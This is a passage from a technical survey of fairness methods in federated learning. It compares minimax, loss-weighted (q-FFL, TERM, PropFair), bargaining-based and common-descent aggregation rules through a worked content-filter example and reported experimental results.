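| | Questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Spanish keyboard, perplexity | Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| | Group of Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| | United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |
| Handwritten characters, accuracy (%) | High-school writers | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| | Census writers | 86.3 | 84.9 |

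The rule succeeded on the handwriting test, where the lowest accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9%. On Stack Overflow, the domain that started worst off improved, but the other domain then became the worst off, so the highest perplexity fell by only 0.4. The lowest accuracy there fell from 24.5% to 23.5%.

On the live keyboard, which Ro and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million phones, the highest perplexity in any domain rose from 56.0 to 60.6. An egalitarian rule should protect whichever domain is worst off under the new model, so by that standard the new model was worse than the old one. Ro and colleagues count the test as a success because Argentina, the hardest domain under FedAvg, improved. If the game had reached its solution, the adversary would have moved weight away from Argentina once another domain's loss was higher. Either training stopped short of that solution, or losses on the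 training phones differed from those in the test.

Long local training is another possible source of error. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, prove that when clients take several steps of a constant size between averages, training generally does not converge to the minimax point. Adjusting the weights may not correct this. In the earlier example of the filter with two settings, each client's loss is 45 at the minimax point but 63 with five local steps. Because the two losses are equal, the adversary leaves the weights unchanged and the error remains. Sun and Wei add a correction like SCAFFOLD's to each local step, and prove that this version converges to the minimax point if the objective curves strongly enough in both players' variables.

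Choosing the domains means deciding whose losses count. Suppose the server puts A and C in one domain and B in another. The first domain's average loss is lowest at x = 1.82, where it is still higher than B's, so the egalitarian filter is at that point and C's loss is 33.5. A's low loss now masks C's high loss in the domain average. The guarantee of Ro and colleagues no longer covers C, because C's data are not a mixture of the two domains' data. Larger domains reduce sampling noise, but they are more likely to contain clients that disagree.

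### Limiting the adversary

The other reply is to shrink Λ. Guarding against every mixture means preparing for a future in which all users resemble C, which the server's operator may have no reason to expect. Mohri and colleagues suggest considering only mixtures with s(λ) below some limit, which keeps the weights close to the data shares. In practice, they replace the limit with a penalty. In the filter example, a limit of 2 caps C's weight at 0.4. The filter then settles at x = 4, where the loss is 8 for A and B and 18 for C.

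*FedeRage* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) limits the weights with a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. Minimising it is equivalent to letting the adversary multiply any weight by at most 1/α. The measure equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. If the limit applied to whole organisations, α = ½ would allow C a weight of 0.2 and give x = 2. Each client keeps and sends only one extra number, an estimate of the loss at which the worst fraction begins. The method can also mix this measure with the ordinary average.

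In FedeRage, the clients' weights before adjustment are their shares of participation, which the server need not know. The adjustment gives limited help to phones that rarely connect. In Rahimi and Kalogerias's example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. FedeRage was more accurate than FedAvg, but a rare client's weight could reach an equal share of 0.2 only if α were 0.25 or less. The limits on weights apply to small batches of data rather than to clients, so a corrupted batch can gain weight just as a neglected client's data can.

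Whether to limit Λ depends on the reason for adopting the rule. Excluding implausible mixtures is sensible if the aim is to prepare for uncertain use. But if the aim is to protect the worst-off client, that client's share of future use does not matter, and every limit reduces the protection.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, account for small samples by replacing each client's loss with the highest loss over distributions close to its data, while keeping the full simplex. In their simulation of demand in six markets, they allowed larger departures from the data for markets with fewer data points. The smallest market supplied 2.5% of the training data but made up 60% of later use. With all clients taking part in every round, the mean squared error was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for agnostic federated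 learning and 0.0136 for their method. When the mixture of markets stayed as it was in training, however, FedAvg had the lowest error, so guarding against a change in the mixture reduced accuracy when no change occurred.

This extra caution helps when a sample is too small, but not when its data are wrong. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, have the server supply a function that scores how suspect each data point is. They subtract the score from the loss, so the adversary gains less by emphasising suspect points. One of their medical examples gives high scores to physiologically implausible measurements, which are probably errors. In another, the model is for young people and older patients' records count as outliers, which is a decision about whom the model should serve. Similarly, if A and B designed the score for the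 content filter, they could treat C's preference for x = 10 as an outlier, and the adversary would gain little by emphasising it.

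## What lies between the sum and the worst case?

The weighted sum puts the content filter at x = 1, and the egalitarian rule puts it at x = 5. Several fairness-weighted methods settle somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues show that most of them have one form: they minimise

p_1 φ(f_1(x)) + … + p_m φ(f_m(x)),

where φ is an increasing function that rises more steeply at higher losses. A reduction in a high loss therefore counts for more than the same reduction in a low one. By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum is

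p_1 φ′(f_1) ∇f_1 + … + p_m φ′(f_m) ∇f_m.

Each training step is thus ordinary federated averaging, except that client i's weight is p_i φ′(f_i) instead of p_i, and the weights change as the losses change.

Because φ is strictly increasing, any change to the model that helps one client and hurts none lowers the sum, so the minimum is always Pareto optimal. Unlike the minimax rule, any rule of this form therefore sets y, the filter's second setting, to the fourth client's preferred value of 3.

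### Federated averaging with weights that depend on loss

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) proposed q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), which raises each client's loss to the power q + 1. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) developed TERM, which uses an exponential function and applies to machine learning in general. Zhang and colleagues' PropFair uses −log(M − f), where f is a client's loss and M is a constant that every client's loss should stay below. The weights in the table are the slopes of these functions, leaving out constants common to all clients.

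| Rule | φ(f) | Weight of client i | Parameter | Setting x | Loss of A and of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | f | p_i | – | 1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| q-FFL | f^(q+1) | p_i f_i^q | q = 1 | 3.25 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| | | | q = 5 | 4.50 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| TERM | e^(af) | p_i e^(af_i) | a = 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.9 | 37.2 |
| | | | a = 0.1 | 3.45 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| PropFair | −log(M − f) | p_i/(M − f_i) | M = 60 | 1.91 | 1.8 | 32.7 |
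| | | | M = 20 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

For q-FFL, the weighted gradients cancel when 0.9x^(2q+1) = 0.1(10 − x)^(2q+1), so

x = 10 / (1 + 9^(1/(2q+1))).

At q = 0, x is FedAvg's setting. As q grows, x approaches 5, the setting of agnostic federated learning. At q = 1, C has 0.32 of the total weight instead of 0.10.

Each rule's parameter determines how much more weight per data point a client gets for having a higher loss. Under q-FFL, a client with twice another's loss gets 2^q times the weight. Under TERM, a client whose loss is one unit higher gets e^a times the weight. Under PropFair, a client's weight doubles when the gap between its loss and M halves. The rules therefore respond differently to changes in the scale or zero point of the losses.

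TERM is also a milder version of the game behind agnostic federated learning. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising its objective is equivalent to playing against an adversary who chooses weights λ_i to maximise

λ_1 f_1 + … + λ_m f_m − (1/a)(λ_1 log(λ_1/p_1) + … + λ_m log(λ_m/p_m)).

The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's weights and the stated ones, divided by a. When a is small, the penalty for moving away from the stated weights is large, so the adversary stays close to them.

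If a is negative, TERM gives less weight to high losses. At a = −0.01 the filter moves to x = 0.67. Li, Beirami and colleagues use negative values to limit the effect of bad data. In one test they replaced 40% of the target values in a drug-discovery dataset with random numbers. On clean data, the prediction error was 2.83 for ordinary least squares, 1.10 for TERM, and 1.07 for a model trained only on the clean examples. The sign of a determines whether the server treats a client with a high loss as a neglected minority or as a source of errors. Li, Beirami and colleagues also offer a two-level version that can discount outlying data points within a client while giving more weight to clients that are badly off.

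The result also depends on where a method applies its weights. q-FedAvg, the solver for q-FFL, does not change local training. The server multiplies each client's movement by f_i^q and adjusts the step size automatically, so a step size tuned for q = 0 works for every q. In PropFair, each client trains on its transformed loss, which amounts to larger local steps when its loss is high. But step sizes stop mattering once the local copies converge. If A, B and C all trained to convergence in each round, their copies would reach 0, 0 and 10 whatever M was, and the average would be back at x = 1. With q-FedAvg and q = 1, the filter would still settle near 3.25.

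### Why q-FFL only resembles alpha-fairness

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues took their idea from communication networks, where engineers use alpha-fairness to divide bandwidth among users. If user i has utility u_i, the rule maximises the sum of u_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or of log u_i when α = 1, which is called proportional fairness. At α = 0 the sum is total utility, and as α grows the rule gives more weight to the worst-off user.

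q-FFL puts the loss f_i in place of u_i and −q in place of α, and minimises instead of maximising. Both rules favour whoever is worse off, but they measure from opposite ends. Alpha-fairness gives a user very high weight when its utility is close to zero, whereas q-FFL gives a client very low weight when its loss is close to zero. Suppose two clients have losses of 0.01 and 0.02, so that the model serves both almost perfectly. At q = 5, q-FFL gives the second client 32 times the weight of the first, exactly as it would if the losses were 1 and 2. If utility were 3 − f, alpha-fairness with α = 5 would also give a ratio of 32 for losses of 1 and 2, but for losses of 0.01 and 0.02 the second client would have only 1.7% more weight. q-FFL can therefore take a good deal from one well-served client to help another.

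No value of q produces proportional fairness either. The corresponding value is q = −1, where the server would minimise the sum of log f_i. Zhang and colleagues point out that this favours unequal losses, because ⅓ and ⅔ have a smaller product than ½ and ½. To get proportional fairness, they first had to define a utility, for which they chose M − f_i.

### Proportional fairness and the Nash bargain

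Utilities u_1*, …, u_m* are proportionally fair if, for every other achievable set of utilities,

p_1(u_1 − u_1*)/u_1* + … + p_m(u_m − u_m*)/u_m* ≤ 0.

In other words, the average percentage change in the clients' utilities from switching to any other model is zero or negative. With M = 60, PropFair's filter gives A and B utilities of 58.2 and C a utility of 27.3. Moving to FedAvg's setting would raise A's and B's utilities by 2.3% and cut C's by 28.6%, a weighted average of −0.8%. Moving to the egalitarian setting would raise C's by 73.9% and cut A's and B's by 18.3%, a weighted average of −9.1%.

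If the achievable utilities form a convex set, the proportionally fair point is the one that maximises the sum of p_i log u_i, or equivalently the weighted product of the utilities. Neural networks don't guarantee convexity, and Zhang and colleagues note that without it a proportionally fair model may not exist, although the product usually still has a maximum.

With equal weights, this product is the one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if talks fail, and Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over it. He derived the solution from four axioms:

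- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally (symmetry).
- Changing the units or zero point of one party's utility does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome either.

The last is independence of irrelevant alternatives, though Zhang and colleagues list monotonicity in its place. Weighting by data size violates symmetry. With M = 60 and equal weights for the three organisations, the filter would settle at 3.9 instead of 1.9.

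PropFair also departs from Nash in how it treats disagreement. If d_i is the loss client i would have without an agreement, its gain is d_i − f_i. PropFair replaces every d_i with the same constant M, as if all clients had equally bad alternatives. Suppose A and B would indeed have losses of 60 without a shared filter, but C would have a loss of only 20. At PropFair's setting C's loss is 32.7, so C would do better to leave. With each client's own d_i in the product and the same data-size weights, the filter moves to x = 4.7 and C's loss falls to 13.9. If instead A and B would have losses of 20 without a shared filter and C a loss of 60, the filter moves to x = 1.

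The example also shows why one might not want to use the true disagreement points. Nash bargaining gives more to a party that would do better without an agreement, so a hospital too small to train its own model would get less because it needs the shared model more. This may be what the parties would realistically agree to, but it is hard to defend as fair. Using the same M for every client avoids this problem.

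In practice, M is a tuning parameter. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 2 to 5 and used M = 2 for three of their four datasets. One of these has 100 classes, and a model that guesses uniformly among them has a loss of log 100, or 4.6, which would make every client's utility negative. The logarithm would then be undefined, so PropFair replaces it with a straight line once the loss is within 0.2 of M or above it. On that line all clients' weights are proportional to p_i, so training starts out as FedAvg with a different step size. M = 2 therefore can't be interpreted as the loss a client would have without a model. An older method that Zhang and colleagues describe sets a separate reference point for each client, equal to its highest loss at any client's preferred model. For the filter that is 50 for everyone, which gives x = 2.16, but this reference point measures a client's loss when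 another client chooses the model, not when there is no deal.

### Bargaining and the axioms of rational choice

The Nash solution conflicts with Independence, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove this with the utilities from Diamond's example and call the result well known. If both parties get 0 when they disagree, Nash's solution gives each of them ½, which the coin toss achieves. An arbitrator who follows Nash must therefore strictly prefer the toss to either outcome. Independence rules this out, because anyone who prefers the toss to one outcome must also prefer the other outcome to that one, which cannot be true for both outcomes.

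A server could avoid the contradiction by averaging the logarithms of utility over the possible results, instead of taking the logarithm of the average. But it might then reject a model that every client prefers. Suppose one model gives each of two clients a utility of 4 for certain, and another gives both 9 or both 1 with equal chances. Both clients prefer the second model because its expected utility is 5, but the server would choose the first because log 4 is greater than the average of log 9 and log 1.

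Peitler and Schlag propose a utilitarian alternative. They rescale each party's utility so that disagreement is 0 and the best outcome that everyone would accept is 1, then add the rescaled utilities. When only C has the good fallback, this gives x = 5.7, compared with 6.2 for Nash's unweighted product. The two rules give similar results here, and the lotteries that separate them in principle don't arise when a server chooses one model with known losses. The objection is therefore stronger against Nash bargaining as a theory of social choice than against using it to pick a filter setting.

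### How much q-FFL helped

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues compared q-FFL with FedAvg on four datasets. For each one they tried nine values of q between 0.001 and 15, and kept the value that most reduced the variance of accuracy across clients while changing average accuracy by no more than one percentage point on held-out data. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Clients | q | Average | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth | Variance |
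|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 724 |
| | | 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 0 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 291 |
| | | 5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 48 |
| Sent140 | 1,101 | 0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 697 |
| | | 1 | 66.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 509 |
| Shakespeare | 31 | 0 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 82 |
| | | 0.001 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 54 |

The most impressive result is on the vehicle data, where the worst-served sensors gained 27 points of accuracy and the best-served lost less than two. The sensors hold similar amounts of data, and weighting them equally raised the worst tenth only to 45.4%, so the gain came mainly from weighting by loss. A vehicle presumably has the same label at every sensor, but a single linear classifier cannot fit all the sensors' data at once.

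The Shakespeare row provides almost no evidence about the rule, because with q = 0.001 a client with double the loss gets only 0.07% more weight, which cannot plausibly change who benefits. The variance also had a spread across runs of 41 for FedAvg and 27 for q-FFL.

The synthetic data contain real conflict, since each client labels its examples with its own randomly drawn rule. On these data, q = 1 raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients by 12 points and lowered the average by about two. But weighting clients equally did nearly as well for the worst tenth, at 30.0%, and gave a higher average, 82.2%. The two methods also give similar results for the filter, with x = 3.25 for q = 1 and x = 3.33 for equal weights. When Li, Sanjabi and colleagues gave all synthetic clients the same labelling rule, q = 1 had no benefit.

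Raising q further on the synthetic data shows a problem with variance as a measure of fairness. Between q = 1 and q = 5, the variance fell from 472 to 369, but average accuracy also fell, from 79.0% to 67.2%. Accuracy for the best tenth of clients dropped from 100% to 94.3%, and for the worst tenth from 31.1% to 30.0%. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues define a fairer model as one whose performance is more uniform, so by their definition q = 5 is fairer, even though it hurt most clients and helped neither the best nor the worst tenth.

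Li, Sanjabi and colleagues also compared q-FFL with agnostic federated learning on two of the datasets that Mohri and colleagues had used. On the Adult census data, accuracy for doctorate holders was 69.9% with FedAvg, 73.0% with the agnostic method and 74.1% with q-FFL at q = 0.01. For shirts in Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 66.0%, 71.4% and, with q = 5, 74.2%. Since the agnostic objective is the limit of large q, a smaller q should not beat it on the worst-off group's training loss. They suspect that the agnostic objective is harder to optimise because it is not smooth. An exponent of 0.01 hardly changes the weights, so the four-point gain over FedAvg for doctorate holders probably came from some other difference in training.

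### Later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested them on three image datasets, which they divided among 10 or 20 clients with a Dirichlet split, and on 20 speaking roles from Shakespeare. All clients took part in every round. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over clients and then the accuracy of the worst tenth, in per cent:

| Dataset | FedAvg | q-FFL | Agnostic | TERM | PropFair |
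|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6 / 53.5 | 57.3 / 47.3 | 64.3 / 56.2 | 63.8 / 56.2 | 64.8 / 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.9 / 25.3 | 28.5 / 23.3 | 30.3 / 25.5 | 30.4 / 26.5 | 31.8 / 28.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 16.1 / 11.8 | 18.8 / 13.1 | 16.4 / 12.3 | 16.4 / 11.6 | 18.0 / 13.5 |
| Shakespeare | 50.5 / 48.3 | 50.7 / 48.8 | 52.5 / 50.1 | 50.9 / 48.5 | 52.3 / 49.8 |

FedAvg did not have the best average accuracy on any dataset, and the agnostic method was best for the worst tenth of clients only on Shakespeare. One would expect each method to lead on its own measure if it had reached its objective. The methods minimise loss rather than maximise accuracy, and FedAvg's objective weights clients by data size, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FedAvg had trouble with optimisation and that the agnostic method overfitted small clients.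 They illustrate the overfitting with two clients whose data come from the same source but whose few samples happen to point in opposite directions. The minimax classifier may then be wrong on half of all new cases, even though an error rate of 10% is possible.

PropFair did best for the worst tenth of clients on all three image datasets. But the data was divided among clients using Dirichlet splits, so the gains may come from better training. On CIFAR-10, all five methods scored more than 20 percentage points below the 86% accuracy that McMahan and colleagues reached with pooled data.

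Hahn, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making*, see the rules as different ways of making one repeated decision. In each round the server sets client i's weight in proportion to

p_i exp(r_i/η),

where r_i is a response to the client's loss and η controls how strongly the server reacts. With η = 1, a response of zero gives FedAvg, q log f_i gives q-FFL and −log(M − f_i) gives PropFair. TERM has r_i = f_i and η = 1/a. Hahn and colleagues object that all of these start afresh from the data shares in every round and forget which clients did badly before. The responses can also grow without limit, so that one extreme loss dominates.

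Their method, AAggFF, is based on algorithms for dividing an investor's wealth among assets. It converts each client's loss into a bounded score that depends on how the loss compares with the round's average, and it accumulates these scores over rounds. When only some clients take part, it estimates the missing scores from those it has observed. Hahn and colleagues bound the regret of the server's choices, meaning how much worse they are than the best fixed weights in hindsight. The bound takes the clients' losses as given, so it does not show which model training will reach. AAggFF also has no parameter like q for setting a point between the sum and the worst case. In the filter example, C would keep gaining weight as long as x was below 5, and Hahn and colleagues describe the overall aim as an approximation to a minimax problem.

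They tested the methods on six datasets with natural divisions between clients. For the worst tenth of clients, the scores were:

| Dataset | Clients | FedAvg | q-FFL | TERM | PropFair | AAggFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berka (tabular records) | 7 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 52.1 |
| MQP (clinical text) | 11 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| ISIC (cancer images) | 6 | 69.9 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 58.4 | 85.2 |
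| CelebA (faces) | 9,343 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 48.1 | 56.7 |
| Reddit (text) | 817 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| SpeechCommands (audio) | 2,005 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 14.5 |

AAggFF came first every time, and its average was the highest on all but MQP. Some of these leads mean little. On Berka, for example, the scores of the worst-off varied by about 25 points between runs. The results for the older methods are more informative. PropFair, which did well in its own paper, was worse than FedAvg for the worst tenth on four of the six datasets. On ISIC, q-FFL's average fell to 41.6%, compared with 87.4% for FedAvg, which looks like a training failure rather than a tradeoff for fairness. The ranking of these methods has changed from one set of experiments to the next.

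Another approach adds a penalty for differences between clients to the average loss. *FAIRVAR* (2025) compares penalties on the variance of clients' losses with penalties on the variance of their gradients. On image classification with all clients taking part, the penalties improved both fairness and overall performance when clients' data differed, particularly with more clients and harder datasets. They made little difference when the data were alike. Penalising gradient variance gave consistently strong results.

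A penalty on loss variance does not have the form of a sum of φ(f_i), and it can violate Pareto optimality. If the server minimises F plus b times the variance, client i's weight becomes

p_i[1 + 2b(f_i − F)],

which is negative when the client's loss is far enough below the average. With a large b, the server would move y away from 3 and raise the fourth client's loss just to make it more like the others'. Penalising gradient variance has a different limitation. In the filter example, C's gradient differs from A's and B's by 10 at every x, so the penalty is constant and the filter stays at 1. The improvements in *FAIRVAR* therefore don't imply that the penalty would help a client like C.

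### Who should choose q?

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues leave q to whoever builds the system and suggest training models with several values to see the trade-off. Their own selection rule allows average accuracy to change by one point, but that limit is itself a judgement. On the synthetic data, an operator willing to give up seven points would have preferred q = 2 to q = 1, because the variance was lower. The values they selected ranged from 0.001 to 5 across datasets, and Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 for all of theirs after finding that training often diverged at 5. Such values reflect how the data and the solver behave, so an operator can't use a value from another system to measure how much fairness people want.

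The clients cannot easily choose q themselves either. In the filter example, x rises steadily with q, so A and B want q = 0 and C wants q as large as possible. A vote on q would therefore be a vote on the filter, and A and B would win it.

Another way to choose q is by clients' attitudes to risk. Suppose a client does not know whether it will be in A's position or C's. If its dislike of a loss f is proportional to f^(q+1), it is indifferent between an even chance of a loss of 0 or 50 and a certain loss of 50 · 2^(−1/(q+1)), which is 25 for q = 0, 35.4 for q = 1 and 44.5 for q = 5. Clients, or the people they represent, could say which of these certain losses they would accept in place of the gamble before they know how the model treats them. On this reading, q-FFL is the sum of transformed losses that Harsanyi's theorem supports for clients who particularly dislike large losses, not a compromise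 with egalitarianism. However, q-FFL applies the same q to every client, and a hospital and an advertiser may have quite different attitudes to risk.

Clients that don't have to share one model can avoid choosing a single value of q. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues trained models with eight values of q and let each vehicle sensor keep whichever model worked best on its own held-out data. Accuracy reached 70.0% for the worst tenth of sensors and 95.8% for the best tenth, so each group did at least as well as under the single value that was best for it.

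## Can every client be guaranteed to gain from the shared model?

The rules described so far produce one model by weighing clients' losses against each other, so any of these rules can leave a client worse off than it was before a round of training, or than if it had trained alone. To keep a round from making any client worse off, some methods move the model only in directions that lower every client's loss. Others search for a model that no group of clients has good reason to abandon. A third approach lets clients have different models, which reduces the need to compromise.

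### Steps that lower every client's loss

Let g_i be client i's gradient at the current model. If the server moves the model a small distance η in the direction −d, client i's loss changes by about −η g_i·d, where g_i·d is the dot product. If g_i·d is positive for every client, all the losses fall, and d is a common descent direction.

One way to find such a direction is to take the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Unless that vector is zero, its dot product with every gradient is positive. The federated method FedMGDA+ (2022) is based on this idea. According to *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026), the FedMGDA+ server first scales the clients' updates to the same length, and keeps the averaging weights within a chosen distance of FedAvg's.

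Other methods edit the updates before averaging them. When two clients' updates have a negative dot product, FedFV removes the component of one that points against the other. With more than two clients, such edits can still produce an average that harms a client. UPGrad avoids this by replacing each client's update with the nearest one that harms no client, then averaging the results.

Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, start instead from FedAvg's average and change it as little as possible. After scaling all the vectors to unit length, the server looks for the direction d closest to the average that satisfies

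g_i·d ≥ τ for every client i,

where τ is a small positive number that sets the minimum progress each client must make. It then restores the original length of the average. If the average already meets every condition, the server leaves it alone.

The methods can give quite different steps. Suppose client 1 has a weight of 0.9 and gradient (3, 0), and client 2 has a weight of 0.1 and gradient (−1, 2). Before any rescaling, the steps are:

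| Rule | Direction d | Rate at which client 1's loss falls | Rate at which client 2's loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (2.60, 0.20) | 7.8 | −2.2 |
| Smallest correction, τ = 0 | (2.16, 1.08) | 6.5 | 0 |
| UPGrad | (2.16, 1.28) | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Shortest average | (0.60, 1.20) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

FedAvg's step raises client 2's loss. The other three rules' steps don't, but they reduce the declared objective F more slowly. F falls at a rate of 6.8 under FedAvg, 5.9 under UPGrad, about 5.8 under the smallest correction and 1.8 under the shortest average.

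### Where the guarantee stops

A model is Pareto stationary if no small step would lower every client's loss. In the content-filter example, the gradient is x for A and B and x − 10 for C. These have opposite signs whenever x is between 0 and 10, so every setting in that range is Pareto stationary. A server that took only common descent steps would move the filter from −5 up to 0 and stop there, where C's loss is 50. Starting from 20, it would stop at 10, and starting from 7, it would not move. The result therefore depends on where training began, which is unrelated to what the clients want. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* (Rao, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes an earlier method for the same reason, that it leaves fairness between clients to chance.

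Pareto stationarity isn't an advantage over FedAvg's objective either. Irshaid and colleagues point out that every stationary point of F is already Pareto stationary, because the clients' gradients, weighted as in F, sum to zero there. The filter setting x = 1 is Pareto stationary, although it gives C a loss of 40.5. Common descent can protect clients on the way to a compromise, but it gives no basis for choosing which compromise to reach.

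FedPCD's conditions cannot be met in this example. Scaled to unit length, A's gradient is 1 and C's is −1, so the server would need a number d that is at least τ and at most −τ. Irshaid and colleagues prove that FedPCD converges, but they assume that a suitable direction always exists and that its angle to every client's update stays below 90 degrees by some margin. Under those assumptions, every client's gradient goes to zero, so the model approaches a point that is stationary for all clients. Clients with a real conflict usually have no such point, so the theorem covers cases of apparent conflict. Irshaid and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to arbitrary combinations of client objectives.

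### Does removing conflict improve the model?

Gwardys and colleagues tested UPGrad by replacing FedAvg's weighted average with it and changing nothing else. They rescaled UPGrad's update to the length of the average, because it was up to three times as long and would otherwise have acted like a larger step size. With CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 20 clients, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.5%. The gain was small (0.78 points) but appeared in 14 of 15 runs.

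They also built a split with as much conflict as possible, giving each of five clients two classes that no other client had. In an average round, 99% of the pairs of updates conflicted, yet UPGrad made no detectable difference to accuracy. Two updates can conflict even when their average helps both clients. For example, the equally weighted average of (3, 0) and (−1, 2) is (1, 1), which lowers both losses. On this split, judging by the updates the clients sent, averaging would have harmed a client in only 6% of rounds.

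To find out where the gains came from, Gwardys and colleagues added two controls. One gave every client the same weight, whatever its data size. The other rotated FedAvg's update by the angle that UPGrad would have used, but in a random direction. They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of pet photographs, with ten runs each. The changes in accuracy relative to FedAvg, in percentage points, were:

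| Method | CIFAR-10 | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| UPGrad | +0.92 | +0.52 |
| Equal client weights | +0.96 | +1.37 |
| Random rotation | +0.17 | −0.01 |

Equal weights ignore conflict, but they matched UPGrad on CIFAR-10 and beat it on the pet photographs. Like equal weights, UPGrad shifts weight towards small clients. On CIFAR-10, the smaller half of the clients had 34% of the weight under FedAvg and 47% under UPGrad. Each client made one pass over its data per round, which tends to make FedAvg's effective weights proportional to the square of data size, so equal weights and UPGrad may both have helped by partly correcting this imbalance. The maximum-conflict split fits this explanation, since its clients had equal amounts of data and there was no imbalance to correct.

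UPGrad's gains also depended on the experimental setup. When only half the clients took part in each round, the gain on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.04 points. On the pet photographs, the original procedure had discarded the same fifth of the training data in every round. Restoring those data reduced the gain to 0.07 points.

On the uneven CIFAR-10 split, the worst-off client's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average, but neither this nor any other measure of fairness remained significant after Gwardys and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. UPGrad's guarantee also failed to hold for the clients' real losses, because its step is harmless with respect to the updates that clients send, and after a full pass over the data those updates are no longer gradients. The cosine of the angle between a typical client's update and its true gradient, which is 1 when the two directions match, fell from 0.85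 in the first round to 0.28 in the last. Judged by the true gradients, UPGrad's step in the last round would have harmed an average of 3.5 of the 20 clients, compared with 9.8 for FedAvg's.

Gwardys and colleagues measured clients' losses before and after selected steps and found that UPGrad raised the loss of 2.4 clients per round, while the ordinary average would have raised it for 7.9. This reduction did not clearly improve the final results of the worst-off clients. In a small exploratory test, each client took one step on all its data, so that updates matched gradients and the guarantee was almost exact. UPGrad's accuracy in this test was 8 points lower than FedAvg's, though with only three runs the difference could be due to chance.

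### FedPCD and the value of a memory

The results for FedPCD look much stronger. Irshaid and colleagues divided three image datasets among 100 clients at three levels of unevenness, with 5 or 10 clients taking part in each round. FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 combinations, and the highest accuracy for the worst tenth of clients in 17. It needed 10% to 44% as many rounds as FedAvg to reach FedAvg's final accuracy.

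These experiments include a feature that the basic method lacks. The server stores the latest update from every client that took part in the last ten rounds, and requires each new step to make progress for those clients too. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Average | Worst tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.5 | 29.9 |
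| FedMGDA+ | 40.3 | 15.8 |
| FedPCD | 74.8 | 58.0 |
| FedPCD with τ = 0 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| FedPCD without stored updates | 59.3 | 29.7 |

Nearly all of FedPCD's improvement over FedAvg depended on the stored updates. Without them, FedPCD was less than two points better on average and no better for the worst-off clients. Requiring positive progress instead of just no harm added about half a point.

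The memory could help by bringing back classes missing from a round, which is unrelated to protecting clients. On this split, most clients hold images of only one or two classes, so ten clients may leave out several classes, and the model can partly forget them. Server momentum also carries earlier updates forward, and it greatly improved accuracy in the most uneven settings that Hsu and colleagues tested. Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods, but not with FedAvg plus server momentum, nor with equal client weights. Those two controls would show whether the constraints on individual clients add anything beyond a memory or a simple change of weights.

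FedMGDA+ did worse than FedAvg on this split, even for the worst tenth of clients. A step that suits all ten participants can still harm the 90 absent clients, and choosing the shortest average update may leave every client with little progress. Storing updates addresses the harm to absent clients, but the server then needs access to each client's update separately, which rules out encryption schemes that reveal only the total. Irshaid and colleagues also define protection only as progress in direction, which doesn't guarantee that a client's loss falls or its accuracy rises.

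### A model that no group has reason to leave

Guarantees about single rounds say little about whether a client should be satisfied with the final model. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, judge that model by whether a group of clients could object to it. Let client i's utility be u_i(x) = M − f_i(x), as in PropFair. A group S of the n clients can block the model x if there is another model x′ such that

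(|S|/n) u_i(x′) ≥ u_i(x) for every client i in S,

with strict inequality for at least one. A model is core stable if no group can block it. The factor |S|/n discounts what a group could achieve alone. A third of the clients can object only if another model would at least triple the utility of each. Taking S to be all the clients shows that a core-stable model is Pareto optimal, and taking S to be a single client shows that everyone gets at least 1/n of the best utility they could have had.

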